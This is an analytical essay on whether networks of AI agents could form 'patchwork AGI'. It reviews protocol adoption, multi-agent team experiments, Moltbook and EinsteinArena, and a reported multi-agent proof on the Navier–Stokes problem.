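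Use of MCP has grown very quickly. In July 2026 its maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that its main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the figure above 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. MCP already had more than 10,000 active public servers when Anthropic donated the protocol, according to the company's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls in August as in January.

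Downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. The 98-fold rise is more impressive, but the foundation doesn't give the January number, and OpenAI was expanding the range of tools that ChatGPT users could connect. A more modest figure from the software company Honeycomb may be more informative. Its director of AI strategy says agents now make nearly 20% of the monthly interactive queries there.

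The larger difficulty is that MCP figures mostly count models using tools, such as calendars, rather than agents interacting with other agents. The Agentic AI Foundation describes companies connecting MCP every day to Salesforce, Jira and internal wikis. Even at Anthropic, the most-used internal servers are for Slack and the company's knowledge base. A2A does connect agents, but its published figures count supporting organisations, not the tasks agents send one another. So there is good evidence that models are using more tools, but much weaker evidence for step 2 of the argument, that AI systems increasingly interact with one another.

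### What could delay it

Tomašev and colleagues think the patchwork would form in a future network, and that its timing depends on economics as well as technology. When businesses adopted electricity and computers, they first had to spend heavily on reorganising their work, and measured productivity could fall before it rose, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. The network will stay sparse and any general ability will come later if agents remain expensive to deploy, but adoption could speed up sharply if shared standards make connecting them almost free.

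*MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes how operators of large systems using the Model Context Protocol (MCP) often had to send all of a user's requests to the same server or share that user's data among all their servers. The July 2026 version of MCP removed this need because each request now carries the information needed to process it. That version also guaranteed companies at least twelve months' notice before the maintainers remove a feature.

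But the maintainers also found that developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation, which means deciding who may see and do what. The new version made the technical side of this safer, but organisations still have to set the policy. A hospital might connect a billing agent in an afternoon and then take six months to decide whether the agent should see patients' records. That delay is also a transaction cost, and a better message format won't shorten it much.

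### Goertzel's network

Ben Goertzel was working on a network of AIs well before the current agent protocols existed. Montes and Goertzel (2019), in *Distributed, decentralized, and democratized artificial intelligence*, complained that a few giant companies dominated AI. Many businesses needed AI services but lacked the capital to develop them, while independent developers struggled to find customers. SingularityNET, which Goertzel founded, is meant to connect these businesses and developers on a network that nobody owns.

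*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes a language in which AI processes would exchange descriptions of their properties and then arrange to cooperate or trade without human help. A2A's agent cards, which came four years later, are much the same idea.

Goertzel differs from Tomašev and colleagues on where general ability would come from. Under the plan in *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), the services on the network would eventually become plug-ins for Hyperon, a system his team is building to be an AGI. Hyperon combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning. This fits his view that a general system is different in kind from a narrow one. The network can make a system like Hyperon more capable, and much harder for one company to control, but he doesn't expect a marketplace of narrow services to become an AGI without such a system.

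So far his programme has delivered infrastructure and early software. In November 2025 SingularityNET invited developers to try Hyperon Alpha 1 and a development network for ASI:Chain, the blockchain on which Hyperon is supposed to run. The following month the ASI Alliance's *ASI:Cloud Exits Beta And Starts Delivering Enterprise-Grade AI Workloads* (2025) announced that ASI:Cloud, which offers developers processors and AI models, was handling live work.

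In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), Goertzel wrote that Hyperon now had a scalable infrastructure. He thought his team was not far from outperforming the big companies' language models "in key practical ways", but said only that they might "manage to pull off" AGI itself. He also wrote that "the intelligence is in the network, not in the snapshot", so anyone who copied the software would lack the shared knowledge and the other agents that made it powerful. Such a network would be a strong form of patchwork AGI, but it is still a design goal. Goertzel conceded that a state might be able to rebuild enough of the network's advantages outside it, and he considered the risk of rich participants capturing its governance an unsolved problem.

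The protocols that spread came from Google and Anthropic, the kind of companies he wanted an alternative to, although both have since handed their protocols over to open foundations.

### Companies and stock markets

Tomašev and colleagues compare networks of agents to companies, research institutions and financial markets, all of which can do things that no member could do alone. CableLabs, a research laboratory for the cable industry, likewise treats organisations, markets and insect colonies as examples of group intelligence. The obvious objection is that if dividing up work makes a group generally intelligent, then companies and stock markets have been general intelligences for centuries.

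Tomašev and colleagues require a network to solve problems across enough different domains, and the stock market falls far short of this. Its prices combine what many traders know, often better than any one of them could, but it produces little other than prices and cannot, for example, translate a letter.

A large company is a harder case, because it can translate letters, write software and organise a wedding. One reasonable reply is that the company is a general intelligence but not an artificial one, since people do the thinking. Tomašev and colleagues draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that a group can have beliefs and aims of its own.

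However, the reply makes companies much weaker evidence for patchwork AGI. A company, like the space agency behind the Moon landings, is made up of people who already have general intelligence, whereas a patchwork of narrow agents would have to produce it from parts that lack it.

A closer comparison would be a company in which each employee could do only one job and could never learn another. It might run well for years. But if a customer asked for something new, the company would need to hire somebody, and it would do so only if an existing employee had the job of noticing such gaps.

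Tomašev and colleagues can fairly say that their agents are not so limited. Many agents run on general-purpose models and are specialised mainly by their tools and harnesses. This makes it more plausible that a network of them could cope with new requests, and so makes the network more like a real company. But the network would then account for less of the general ability, because the models would already have much of it.

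### People in the network

A network of agents may also include people, who could be supplying whatever the agents lack. Tomašev and colleagues admit that human participation arguably "trivializes" their idea. Almost any software could pass for an AGI if it could ask a person for help whenever it got stuck.

They therefore offer a weaker definition for mixed networks. A network still qualifies if its agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, and people do only tasks that are highly specialised or require physical action.

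Letting a network pay people to do physical tasks seems harmless. AGI is usually defined by intellectual tasks, and we learn little about a network's intelligence if it pays somebody to photograph a leaking roof.

Specialised tasks are more of a problem, because answering a narrow question can require a lot of general understanding. Suppose agent A pays an accountant $40 to say whether one footnote in a company's filings looks odd. To answer, she may draw on her knowledge of the industry, the finance director's last job, and how people write when they don't want to be understood.

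Researchers could test how much the people contribute by removing them and seeing what the network can no longer do. The people were supplying the intelligence if the network now fails at nearly everything unfamiliar, but not if it fails only where the law requires a human signature.

Most networks in 2026 would probably fail the weaker definition because people still set the objectives and often approve the important steps. Making a WeChat call through a Huawei phone's assistant requires two authorisations. The July version of MCP gives tools a new way to pause and request a missing detail or confirmation from the user, and the database company Supabase welcomed it as a way to check with users before deleting their data.

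The definition also conflicts with the paper's own picture of a mature economy of agents, in which people mainly do "orchestration and verification". If people do the orchestration, the agents are not solely responsible for coordinating the work, and that economy would not qualify as patchwork AGI even in the weaker sense. The conflict would mostly disappear if people chose only the objectives and the agents did the rest, but the agents would then not be setting the objectives themselves.

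This last requirement, that the agents set their own goals, is probably too strict. Most employees don't choose their company's objectives, and that doesn't make them less intelligent. If people asked a network only for an honest report on a company by Friday, and the agents worked out everything else, it would be odd to deny them general intelligence because someone else chose the task.

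## When a team of agents beats its best member

On its strong reading, step 3 of the argument holds that agents working together can do better than the best of them working alone. The collective gain is the amount by which they do better. If a team scores T on a set of tasks, and its N members would score S₁, S₂, …, S_N on the same tasks alone, then:

collective gain = T − max(S₁, S₂, …, S_N)

Suppose three agents would score 40%, 50% and 65% alone, and 70% together. Their collective gain is 5 points over the best agent. The gain over the average member is about 18 points, but sending every task to the best agent would achieve about 13 of those.

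A fair comparison must also give the single agent the same tools and total computation as the whole team, and let it use them as well as it can. If a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three copies will be right 64.8% of the time. But a single copy that answers three times and goes with its own majority will do exactly as well, so the improvement comes from the extra computation and not from having three agents. An unmatched comparison may still be useful to a customer who wants the best answer at any price, but it can't show that the agents gained anything by interacting.

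### A general factor in groups

Groups of people may have a general ability of their own. In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues reported that groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others. They attributed this to a single statistical factor, c, much like the general factor that psychologists find in individual intelligence tests. According to the review *Collective Intelligence in Humans* (2012), c explained 30–40% of group performance. Groups scored higher on c if their members were good at reading other people's feelings, and scores also depended on how members took turns in conversation. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) notes that c is not strongly correlated with the average intelligence of a group's members or with that of the most intelligent one. The psychologists Woodley and Bell objected in 2011 that c might largely reflect the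 members' personalities.

A similar factor in teams of AI agents would matter for step 4, breadth, because a team that did well on the tasks researchers had tried would probably do well on others. But it would not establish a collective gain, because Woolley's factor measures groups against one another, and a group can beat every other group while doing worse than its cleverest member would have done alone.

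It isn't clear that anyone has measured such a factor in teams of language-model agents. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) concerns a general factor in the test scores of individual models. Models with more parameters scored higher on it, with diminishing returns, but this isn't direct evidence about groups. *Superminds Test* (2026) applies Woolley's approach to whole societies of agents by setting them structured tasks instead of inferring their intelligence from how much they talk to one another.

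### Teams against single agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested single agents and teams on six sets of tasks, giving both the same prompts and tools. They used nine models, all older than GPT-6 Astra: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano from OpenAI; Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro from Google; and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5 from Anthropic.

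Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator that assigns the work and checks the results. The members of a decentralised team debate with one another, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some direct discussion. Five arrangements, nine models and six sets of tasks would make 270 configurations, but Anthropic had withdrawn Sonnet 3.7 before it could be tested on two of the sets, which left 260.

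The members of each team were copies of one model, so the single agent was also the best member. These are the average scores:

| Tasks | Single agent | Best kind of team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +80.8% |
| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +5.6% |
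| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +1.7% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% |
| Making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% |

Independent teams in Minecraft had the worst result, scoring 17.0%, a fall of 70.0%. The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%.

On the financial questions, a single agent looked up news, then company filings, and covered too little. In a centralised team, one agent dealt with regulation and news, another read the filings, a third assessed the effect on the company's operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. This closely resembles the financial report that Tomašev and colleagues imagined, except that every agent had the same tools, so the experiment gives some support to the strong reading of step 3.

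Minecraft was different because each step depended on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts six pieces of diorite in a grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took no time to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

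Some of Kim and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their claim that they matched the budgets. They limited a single agent to ten steps, while the three working agents in a centralised team could take up to 45 between them. Centralised teams also had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) as a single agent. Since their overall success rate was almost the same, they must have used about three times as many tokens. If so, the teams' losses count even more strongly against them, and extra computation may explain part of their gain on financial tasks.

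Larger teams also put more of their effort into coordination. A single agent took about seven turns per task, and Kim and colleagues extrapolate that a team of ten would take about 157. Under a fixed budget, they expect each agent to have too little left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members.

### The 45% ceiling

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents start to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks. This could happen because a strong agent leaves less for the others to improve, while their messages use just as much computation.

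The tendency is plausible, but the figure is shaky. It is the ratio of two estimates from a statistical model. One, the direct effect of adding agents, is indistinguishable from zero. The other, how much the benefit of extra agents shrinks as the single agent gets better, is significant if all 260 results are treated as independent (p = 0.004), but not after a correction for results that come from the same set of tasks (p = 0.105). Kim and colleagues say the ceiling holds after the correction, but the finding that holds is the expected one that systems score higher on tasks where a single agent also scores higher.

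The scores don't follow the rule closely either. Decentralised teams gained on office tasks, where a single agent already scored 62.9%. Centralised teams lost 19.2% on command-line tasks, where a single agent scored only 34.4%.

Newer results support the tendency for teams to help weaker models more, but they give less support to the supposed 45% ceiling. Kim and colleagues repeated the website test with three later models. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. The models that did worse alone gained more. But none of the three scored above 45% alone, so this test could not show whether gains turn into losses above that level. *AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gain above it. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, DeepSeek-v4-Flash scored 56.2% alone and 71.2% in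 a team of two, although the team may have had more computation.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These numbers estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on records of what the agents did. Independent teams could not have failed 17 times as often as a single agent, which already failed at about half of the tasks. Measured by the number of failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

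Central checking probably helps. An orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, and independent teams did worse than every other kind of team on five of the six sets of tasks. But the independent teams in this experiment couldn't even take a vote, so they were not hard to beat.

### When thirty agents count as one

A team has little to gain from extra members if they all make the same mistakes. Statisticians who run surveys have a formula for a similar problem, since a pollster learns less from ten members of one family than from ten strangers. If the answers of N agents have a correlation of r with one another, the effective team size is:

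N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Averaging N independent answers divides their variance by N. If each pair of answers has correlation r, the variance of the average is 1 + (N − 1)r times as large, so the N answers are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. Thirty agents are worth 30 independent agents if r is 0, 7.7 if r is 0.1, and one if r is 1. If r stays the same as the team grows, the team can never be worth more than 1/r independent agents.

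In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) applied this formula to teams of up to thirty debating agents. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, who found in the early twentieth century that people pulling a rope each contribute less as the group grows. The agents first answered a question separately, then saw one another's answers and revised their own twice, and a vote decided the team's answer.

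Thirty copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of 0.886 on hard multiple-choice questions, so their effective size was 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.886), or about 1.12. Teams of 30 that combined Qwen with two other model families, Llama and Ministral, had a correlation of 0.735 and an effective size of about 1.34. A thousand copies of Qwen with a correlation of 0.886 would still have an effective size of only about 1.13.

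These results agree with the paper's, as expected, because Bertalanič and Fortuna first measured the effective size from the variety of the team's answers, then used the formula backwards to find the correlation. They also measured directly how often pairs of agents agreed. On the formula's scale, this agreement was 0.939 for the copies and 0.843 for the mixed team, which gives effective sizes of 1.06 and 1.18. By either method, mixing the models helps a little, but thirty agents still have an effective size barely above one.

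A small effective size does no harm when all thirty agents agree on the right answer, because variety couldn't improve the result. But these teams were often unanimous and wrong. On a set of graduate-level science questions, all thirty copies of Qwen gave the same wrong answer 48% of the time, which no method of counting votes can correct.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested whether debate was responsible for the improvements often credited to it. On difficult arithmetic problems, the team's accuracy rose from about 10% to 26.4% with debate, and to 28.2% when each agent instead reconsidered only its own earlier answer. The agents did learn from one another, since in teams of ten they changed wrong answers to right ones about 18 times as often as the reverse. But they would have improved about as much on their own, and debate made their answers far more alike. Thirty agents had an effective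 size of 1.8 after debating, compared with 6.1 after reconsidering alone.

Simulated agents had shown a similar weakness years earlier. In *Agent-based models of collective intelligence* (2018), groups did far worse than agents working separately when their members copied more successful peers too readily or when the groups were too large.

Most of the evidence on language models in this section comes from small models. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro only by itself, because their theory predicts that copies of it would nearly always agree. Consistent with this, teams of a larger Qwen model were more uniform in their tests than teams of the small one.

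More importantly for patchwork AGI, all of their agents answered the same question, without tools or separate roles. The agents in Kim and colleagues' financial teams looked for different things, so they had no reason to give the same answer. Shared blind spots could still harm such a team. If the agents and their orchestrator all run the same model, and it misunderstands how airlines report revenue, the orchestrator probably won't catch the error.

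### When teamwork starts to pay

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, January 2026) sets out a theory of when a team can beat the best single agent with the same total budget. Besides shared mistakes, the theory accounts for the information lost in messages and the limited number of messages an agent's context window can hold. If an orchestrator can read 8,000 tokens and each message is 400 tokens long, it can read messages from at most 20 agents. A larger team needs several layers of coordinators, and information can be lost at every layer.

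Suppose each agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 55% of the time, mistakes are independent, and each coordinator takes a majority vote of three. If the messages are perfect, the coordinator is right 57.5% of the time. Its advantage over a coin toss grows from 5 points to 7.5, and another layer increases it further. But if the coordinator misreads one message in five, it is right only 54.5% of the time, which is worse than a single agent. Each further layer then brings the team's accuracy closer to 50%. For weak agents in groups of three, the threshold is one misread message in six. Liu and colleagues call this abrupt switch from growth to collapse a phase transition.

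A team is justified only if it improves performance more than spending the same budget on one agent would. In the example with perfect messages, tripling the number of agents multiplies the advantage by about 1.5. If tripling one agent's computation would multiply its advantage by 1.8, the single agent is the better choice. Liu and colleagues write the general condition for preferring a team as s > β, where s is the rate at which performance grows with the number of agents and β is the rate at which it grows with one agent's computation. The condition applies only until the benefits of adding agents level off.

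Adding agents to a team helps less when they make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues' simplest example is a team of agents that estimate a number. If each coordinator averages five estimates, every layer multiplies the squared error by r + (1 − r)/5, where r is the correlation between the agents' errors. Doubling the number of agents then reduces the squared error by about 36% if r is 0.2, by 20% if r is 0.5, and by only 4% if r is 0.886. If doubling one agent's computation would reduce its squared error by 25%, doubling the number of agents is better when r is below about 0.39. With r at 0.2 and messages of 400 tokens, it is best for each agent to use about 1,900 tokens on its own work, and passing on the results takes another 1,000 tokens per agent.

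Averaging cannot remove all the error that the messages introduce. If the agents are already more accurate than their messages, adding layers makes the result worse. This would explain why strong agents sometimes perform worse in a team, though it gives no reason to expect the losses to start at 45%.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory in simulations built on its own assumptions, and they argue that it fits the results of Kim and colleagues. The theory explains well how a team can fail even when every member is competent. To predict whether a particular team will succeed, someone would first have to measure how correlated its members' errors are, how much information is lost in their messages, and how much a single agent improves with more computation.

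### Two teams that gained in 2026

In AgentFugue, a system by Hu and colleagues, two agents work on the same problem and share notes. When an agent fills its allotted context, a smaller model summarises what the agent has established, tried and ruled out. The summary replaces the original text in the agent's context, and the other agent can read it too. If a note looks useful, an agent can ask for details, and the smaller model answers from the full record.

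Two copies of DeepSeek-v4-Flash working this way scored 71.2% on the web-search test, compared with 59.0% for an ordinary team of two that shared results only at the end. Both teams had the same budget per agent, so sharing notes seems to have helped. The note-sharing team also did better on HLE, a set of expert-written questions, scoring 49.5% against 43.5% for the ordinary team and 42.0% for one agent. Hu and colleagues also report gains for teams that mix models.

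These gains may not all come from teamwork, though. Hu and colleagues don't show that the single agent had as much computation as the two together. It also lacked the note-writing model they had trained for the job, which could have helped even a single agent by freeing space in its context. A fairer comparison would give a single agent the same model and twice the computation.

Agents that debate see one another's answers and tend to converge on the most popular one. An agent that instead reads a finding, such as "the 1987 company register doesn't list this person", can skip a dead end without adopting another agent's conclusion.

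The other study, *Collective Intelligence with Foundation Models* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026), tested a team of five different models on problems from eight subjects, including physics and economics. Llama, Hermes and Qwen each wrote three drafts and kept the best. DeepSeek-R1 then criticised and revised the three solutions, and GPT-OSS combined them into one.

The team scored 0.63, compared with 0.52 for Llama answering directly. Most of the improvement came without mixing models. Llama scored 0.60 when it played every part itself with one solver, and 0.61 with three solvers. Mixing models added only 0.02, and the mix included much larger models, such as Hermes, which has almost six times as many parameters as Llama.

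The mixed team beat all three of its solvers, but its best member could have been the critic or the model that combined the solutions. The team also needed at least 13 separate pieces of work for each problem. The score averages how close a solution is in meaning to a reference solution and what share of the reference's numbers appear in it, so a score of 0.63 doesn't mean that 63% of the answers were right.

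Kim and colleagues also tested mixed teams, usually pairing a strong model with a weaker one from the same company. Under an orchestrator, these teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher. So there is some evidence that mixing models helps, but the effect is small and can easily disappear if the added model is weak.

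The orchestrator may not have to be the most capable member of the team. In all three model families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did slightly better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers. With GPT-5 as the strong model and GPT-5 nano as the weak one, the first arrangement scored 21% and the second 19%. The difference is small on 100 questions, but it is some evidence against the worry that a network's general ability must come from its orchestrator. It doesn't show that narrow workers would be enough, since the strong workers were general-purpose models.

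### Which tasks and teams support the argument

The strong reading of step 3 is most plausible for research that agents can divide into separate searches, such as the financial questions. Each agent can work for some time without knowing what the others have found, then send its result in a short message to an orchestrator that can check it. The case is stronger if a single agent does the job badly and if the agents tend to make different mistakes. Work in which each step depends on the last supports the claim much less. Ngo's doubts about dividing up an essay fit this pattern, because the writer's changing overall impression is hard to put into a message.

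A network could send financial questions to a centralised team and Minecraft tasks to a single agent, getting the gain from teams without the loss. An average change of −0.3% is therefore less discouraging than it sounds. It may be possible to automate the choice, since Kim and colleagues' statistical model identified the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations they had held back for testing. But the same statistical model predicted that hybrid teams would do best with all three of the later models, and it was wrong each time.

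These experiments are also weak evidence about networks of narrow systems, because their agents ran on general-purpose models. The gains came mostly from dividing up searches, checking work and sharing notes. The experiments leave open whether a chemistry program and a legal program could together accomplish something that neither could do alone.

A higher score also doesn't necessarily show a new ability. A single agent answered 34.9% of the financial questions correctly. The team may have solved problems that the agent never could, or it may have been more reliable on problems that the agent solves only sometimes. Researchers could find out by giving a single agent a hundred attempts at each question and looking for questions that the team answers correctly but the agent never does. Patchwork AGI would need abilities that no single agent has, across a very wide range of tasks.

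## What very large populations of agents have done

The largest teams in those experiments had thirty agents. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect billions of people to interact with hundreds of billions of agents. They write that "the intelligence explosion is already here", by which they mean the appearance of a new kind of social group that is more intelligent than its members. They think I. J. Good's version, in which a machine rewrites itself, is almost certainly wrong.

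### Earlier leaps in intelligence

Evans and colleagues argue that this has happened several times before. Among primates, intelligence increased with the size of the social group, not the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let people accumulate knowledge over generations without rediscovering all of it, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the "cultural ratchet". Writing, law and bureaucracy put some of this shared intelligence into institutions that outlasted the people in them. Sumerian grain accounting worked even though the scribes who kept the accounts didn't understand what they did for the economy.

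In their view, AI continues the sequence. Language models learn from the record of human communication, and agents can now form groups of their own. An agent with a hard problem might start copies of itself, give each one part of the problem, and let any copy that gets stuck do the same.

The primate example fits this argument badly. Evans and colleagues say that the earlier leaps were not upgrades to individual brains. But the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, whose work they cite, found that primate species living in larger groups have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. On his account, group life favoured individuals with better brains. If AI followed the same pattern, groups of agents would matter mainly because they led developers to build better models.

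Language and writing are better examples. But like companies, they connected people who already had general intelligence, so they are weak evidence about groups whose members lack it.

The examples are also all successes, but many large groups never become any cleverer. Language and writing were so powerful because they preserved discoveries for other people to use, and a large population doesn't automatically have a way to do this.

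It is also unclear how much of what is "already here" is artificial. Evans and colleagues count both debate-like reasoning inside single models and the many ways people now work with AI. Such a mixed society would not be AGI if the people were still supplying much of the general intelligence. Evans and colleagues are more cautious about populations of agents. They describe OpenClaw, software for running agents that persist on a computer, and Moltbook, a social network for agents, as "embryonic glimpses" of the future.

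The idea that intelligence comes from interaction is older than language models. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) objected to defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals, because this takes the agent and its goals for granted. They described it instead as a process in which interacting parts organise themselves into agents. Intelligence therefore requires parts that influence one another but remain distinct, since parts that don't interact don't form a system, and if all the parts behave alike, most of them are redundant. The thirty copies of Qwen that gave the same wrong answer were not distinct enough, while the agents on Moltbook had too little influence on one another.

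### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They debated whether they were conscious and founded a religion about crustaceans. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity".

People were behind much of this activity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts running the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. Anyone with an access key could post as any agent.

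Li used the timing of agents' posts to estimate how many were acting on their own. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, but its owner can tell it to post at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 5 and 4 hours give a ratio of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.3.

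Li counted agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. By this test, 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts were autonomous and 54.8% were human-influenced. None of the six viral phenomena Li traced started with a clearly autonomous agent.

The first figure is probably too low, because an agent can decide each time it wakes whether to post. If it posted at random half the times it woke, its ratio would be about 0.7, and Li would class it as unclear. To count as autonomous, it would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it woke. Random skipping can't push the ratio above 1 in the long run, so it doesn't explain the second figure, though long interruptions might explain part of that figure.

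The agents on Moltbook also learned little from one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that they hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they talked with. No agent stayed influential for long, and the population never developed shared points of reference. Despite all their conversation, the agents showed no sign of a cultural ratchet, in which a population keeps and builds on what its members learn.

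### Testing two million agents

By April, Moltbook had more than two million agents. *Superminds Test* describes an experiment testing whether these agents could solve problems together. The researchers added agents that looked like ordinary members, had them post problems at three levels of difficulty, and did not steer the discussions that followed.

At the hardest level, the researchers posted 2,158 questions from HLE, the expert-written test that Hu and colleagues also used. They counted a question as jointly solved if the discussion as a whole reached the right answer, which happened for three questions (0.14%). Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. Many of Moltbook's agents ran on these two models. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the gap would probably have been even wider with it on.

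The population scored low mainly because 98.4% of the questions received no comments. Only 35 did, and the discussions reached the right answer to three of those. GPT-5.2 answered five of the 35 correctly and Claude answered seven. Four questions had at least one comment with the right answer, so there is no sign that discussion improved on the best individual comment. However, 35 questions are too few to be sure. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, and many just praised the question.

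The researchers also checked whether the discussions contained useful hints. They removed any comments that gave an answer and showed the rest to nine models. Three models then did better on the 35 questions, five did worse and one did the same.

The second level required only school arithmetic, but the researchers put the necessary facts in separate comments. One post asked how many points a girl called Ara had scored in four years of basketball. The comments said that she played 40 games a year and scored 21 points in each, so the answer was 3,360. Of 103 posts like this, 93 received no reply from the site's own agents. When agents did attempt an answer, they were right 11 times out of 12.

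At the easiest level, agents only had to continue a count, for example by replying "2" to a post that started at 1. Of the 50 posts, 35 received no replies. The other 15 received 17 comments, six of which gave the correct next number.

These results show more about whether the agents joined in than about what they could have done together, because nobody had told them to solve problems. Similarly, if hardly anyone answered an exam question pinned to a noticeboard in a busy railway station, this wouldn't show that the passengers were bad at exams. To test the population's ability, researchers would have to instruct the agents to work on the questions.

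The experiment counts against one version of the gradual-emergence view, in which general ability forms simply because enough agents can contact one another. For that to happen, agents would have to work on one another's problems without being instructed to. On Moltbook they almost never did, even though there were two million of them and they could easily solve the problems.

Researchers still disagree about whether anything significant happened on Moltbook. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that agent populations may coordinate when they share a task with real consequences, which Moltbook did not provide. Two other populations in 2026 had shared problems to solve and accomplished much more.

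### Open problems and a public scoreboard

*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where anyone's agents can work on unsolved mathematical problems. The agents have different owners and can run on different models, and no orchestrator directs them. A program scores every solution they submit. They can download the best solution so far and discuss each problem on its own forum, so a discovery by one agent remains available to the rest.

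The site opened in March 2026, and by May its agents had improved the best known results for 11 of its 15 problems. Some of the improvements were tiny. The score for spacing 50 points as widely as possible on a sphere rose from 0.5134719 to 0.5134721.

A more substantial result concerned the kissing number, which is the most spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions. Nobody knows the exact number in eleven dimensions, but the best known arrangement before EinsteinArena had 593 spheres.

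For a while, several agents made small adjustments to an arrangement of 594 spheres that still overlapped. An entrant called alpha_omega_agents then found a different arrangement with less than a tenth of the overlap, and others refined it. An agent called KawaiiCorgi switched to a better optimisation method and reduced the overlap to almost nothing. It also noticed that certain quantities describing the arrangement were very close to whole numbers. When it rounded them, the overlap disappeared and the arrangement was valid.

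This is good evidence that independent agents can build on one another's work without an orchestrator. But their work only raised the record to 594. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the result to 604, so most of the advance came after the organisers stepped in. They also don't compare the population with a single agent given the same total computation. The site doesn't require people to say who runs an agent, so it's hard to tell how much help the agents had.

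The problems also suit this kind of cooperation unusually well, because a program can check whether one answer is better than another, but the organisers had to keep strengthening their checking programs against invalid solutions. They acknowledge they haven't shown that the same design would work in fields such as computational biology.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The most impressive result from a large population came from a team of about 10,000 agents that OpenAI had planned. In September 2026, the agents proved that a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allowed a smooth flow to break down in this way. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its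 seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution.

They took 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting the proof into a form a computer could check, and checking it.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains part of how the company organised the work. On 1 September its researchers set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and several others. They divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always remain smooth, and others that they can break down.

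One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, so they moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result.

They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After a while they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts comparing the process to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups". OpenAI's account doesn't explain how the 10,000 agents in the successful group divided the work among themselves.

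While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. They seem to have done a lot of work between messages. This fits the small-team experiments, in which teams did badly when they used their budgets on coordination.

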